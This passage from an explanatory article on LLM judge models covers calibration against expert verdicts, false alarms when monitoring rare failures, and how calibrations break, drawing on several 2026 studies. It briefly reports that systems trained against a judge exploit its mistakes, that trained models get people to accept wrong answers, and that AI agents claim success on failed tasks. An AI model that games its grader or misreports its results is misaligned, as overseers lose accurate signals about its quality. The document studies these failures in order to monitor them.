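Random examples with expert verdicts raised Qwen's correlation to 0.634, so about half of its improvement didn't depend on choosing relevant examples. Much of the rest may have come from correcting Qwen's main mistake when it had no examples, which was ranking the human drafts too low. If the AI systems were in the right order, moving the human drafts from eighth place to fifth would raise the correlation from 0.66 to 0.88. Examples in which experts prefer human drafts, and suggestions copied from human drafts,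 could easily raise the human drafts' rank without making the judge better at comparing two AI systems.

Zhao and her co-authors also tested LitJudge on a held-out fifth of the AI sub-fields. They call the transfer robust but don't discuss its size. In a pilot study in biology, the correlation on overall utility rose from 0.59 to 0.88. These results are encouraging for new topics, but they don't show how LitJudge would handle a new system, since the biology pilot used largely the same AI systems as the main study. Zhao and her co-authors warn that a judge with such examples may favor conventional reviews and fashionable topics, and they recommend using it during development and to decide what experts should read.

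### Rare failures and false alarms

Many organizations use judge models to monitor deployed products for failures. If the failures are rare, even an accurate judge mostly raises false alarms. Suppose one review in 1,000 contains an invented experiment, and a judge flags 95% of those reviews and 5% of the others. In 100,000 reviews, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 of the rest. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 out of 5,090, or 1.9%. Catching all 100 bad reviews would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

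False alarms also make it hard to show that a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's error rates to convert a limit on real failures into a limit on flags. With the judge above, a limit of 1% failures becomes a limit of 5.9% flags, but a system with no failures would still be flagged 5.0% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to know the false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes thousands of good reviews. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge of AI agents' work raised no false alarms in 100 runs without faults. If 5% of runs had faults, its precision could still be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

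*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that judge models at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, recorded about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model checked these failures and didn't confirm 94% of them. The company's analysts were spending their time on flags that didn't call for any change to the product.

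The team adjusted 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as bias or excessive praise. They chose the best model for each judge and rewrote most of the rubrics to count only clear or widespread problems. They also ran most of the judges several times on the same text, and now send a case to the main queue only if every run fails it. If five runs were independent, a false alarm that appears in 10% of runs would appear in all five only once in 100,000 cases. But a judge that catches a real failure 90% of the time would catch it in all five runs only 59% of the time, so this method works best for obvious failures.

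On 2,482 invented test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judges also caught all 570 cases that the team had written as obvious failures.

These figures probably make the new setup look better than it is. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on new ones. They also checked all 88 of the later flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the earlier 4,002, which could have missed some correct flags. Neither problem could plausibly account for most of the drop in flags. The study also doesn't show how many moderate failures the stricter judges now miss.

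### What invalidates a calibration

A new version of the judge model can have different error rates. At MagicSchool, an upgrade by the model's vendor cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, although the product hadn't changed. The evaluator can measure the new error rates by running the new judge on the old calibration set, which requires no further work from the experts. Recording the exact model version and prompt with every score makes such a change easier to find.

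A new kind of text is harder to deal with, because the old labels no longer help. Some monitoring tools regularly run the judge on a fixed set of labeled analyses. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the judge but never a change in the texts. If a new literature review system makes subtler mistakes, the judge's specificity on the new reviews falls while its score on the fixed set stays the same, so only expert verdicts on the new reviews would reveal the drop. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for different error rates in different groups of texts, which helps if the evaluator can identify the groups in advance and has labels from each.

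A calibration also fails when developers train a system to get high scores from the judge. Training rewards whatever the judge passes, including bad reviews that it passes by mistake, so those become more common. Li cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which a model's score from a fixed automatic grader kept rising after its true quality had begun to fall. Similarly, in a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback made people more likely to accept the trained model's wrong answers. Even without training, a developer who tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest judge score is partly selecting for the judge's mistakes, and so needs new expert labels on reviews written with that prompt.

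### Choosing which analyses experts read

Which analyses the experts should read depends on whether their job is to find failures or to measure quality. To find failures, they should read the analyses most likely to contain them, but a judge model may be bad at identifying those. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for AI agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. When each method could flag a tenth of the cases, a small statistical model found 72% of these failures and the best judge model found 13%. Flagging a tenth at random would have found about 10%.

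To measure quality, experts need a sample that includes analyses the judge passed as well as those it failed. Otherwise, nobody learns how many bad analyses the judge missed. Suppose a judge fails 100 of 1,000 analyses, and the experts read all 100 and a random 45 of the 900 that passed. They find 60 bad analyses in the first group and 3 in the second. Each analysis in the second group represents 20, so the estimate is 60 + 3 × 20, or 120 bad analyses, twice the number found among the failed ones. The estimate is rough because half of it comes from three analyses, and reading more of the passed ones would improve it most.

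The evaluator can change these proportions as results come in, as long as every analysis keeps a known, nonzero chance of going to an expert. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) sets a minimum for that chance. A good judge model allows a lower minimum with the same precision, but human verdicts remain important for reliable results. More sophisticated selection doesn't always improve precision. When Li had experts label more of the tasks on which the judge gave two agents different verdicts, the intervals were slightly wider than with a random sample and PPI++ (14.6 points against 13.8).

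Evaluators can also save expert time by rejecting bad judge models first. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students by checking for missing scores, favoritism towards related models and unusual disagreement with other judges. They found one judge that flagged invented facts in the coach's answers when no other judge did. These checks can't show that the remaining judges are accurate, and no dental expert has graded the answers yet.
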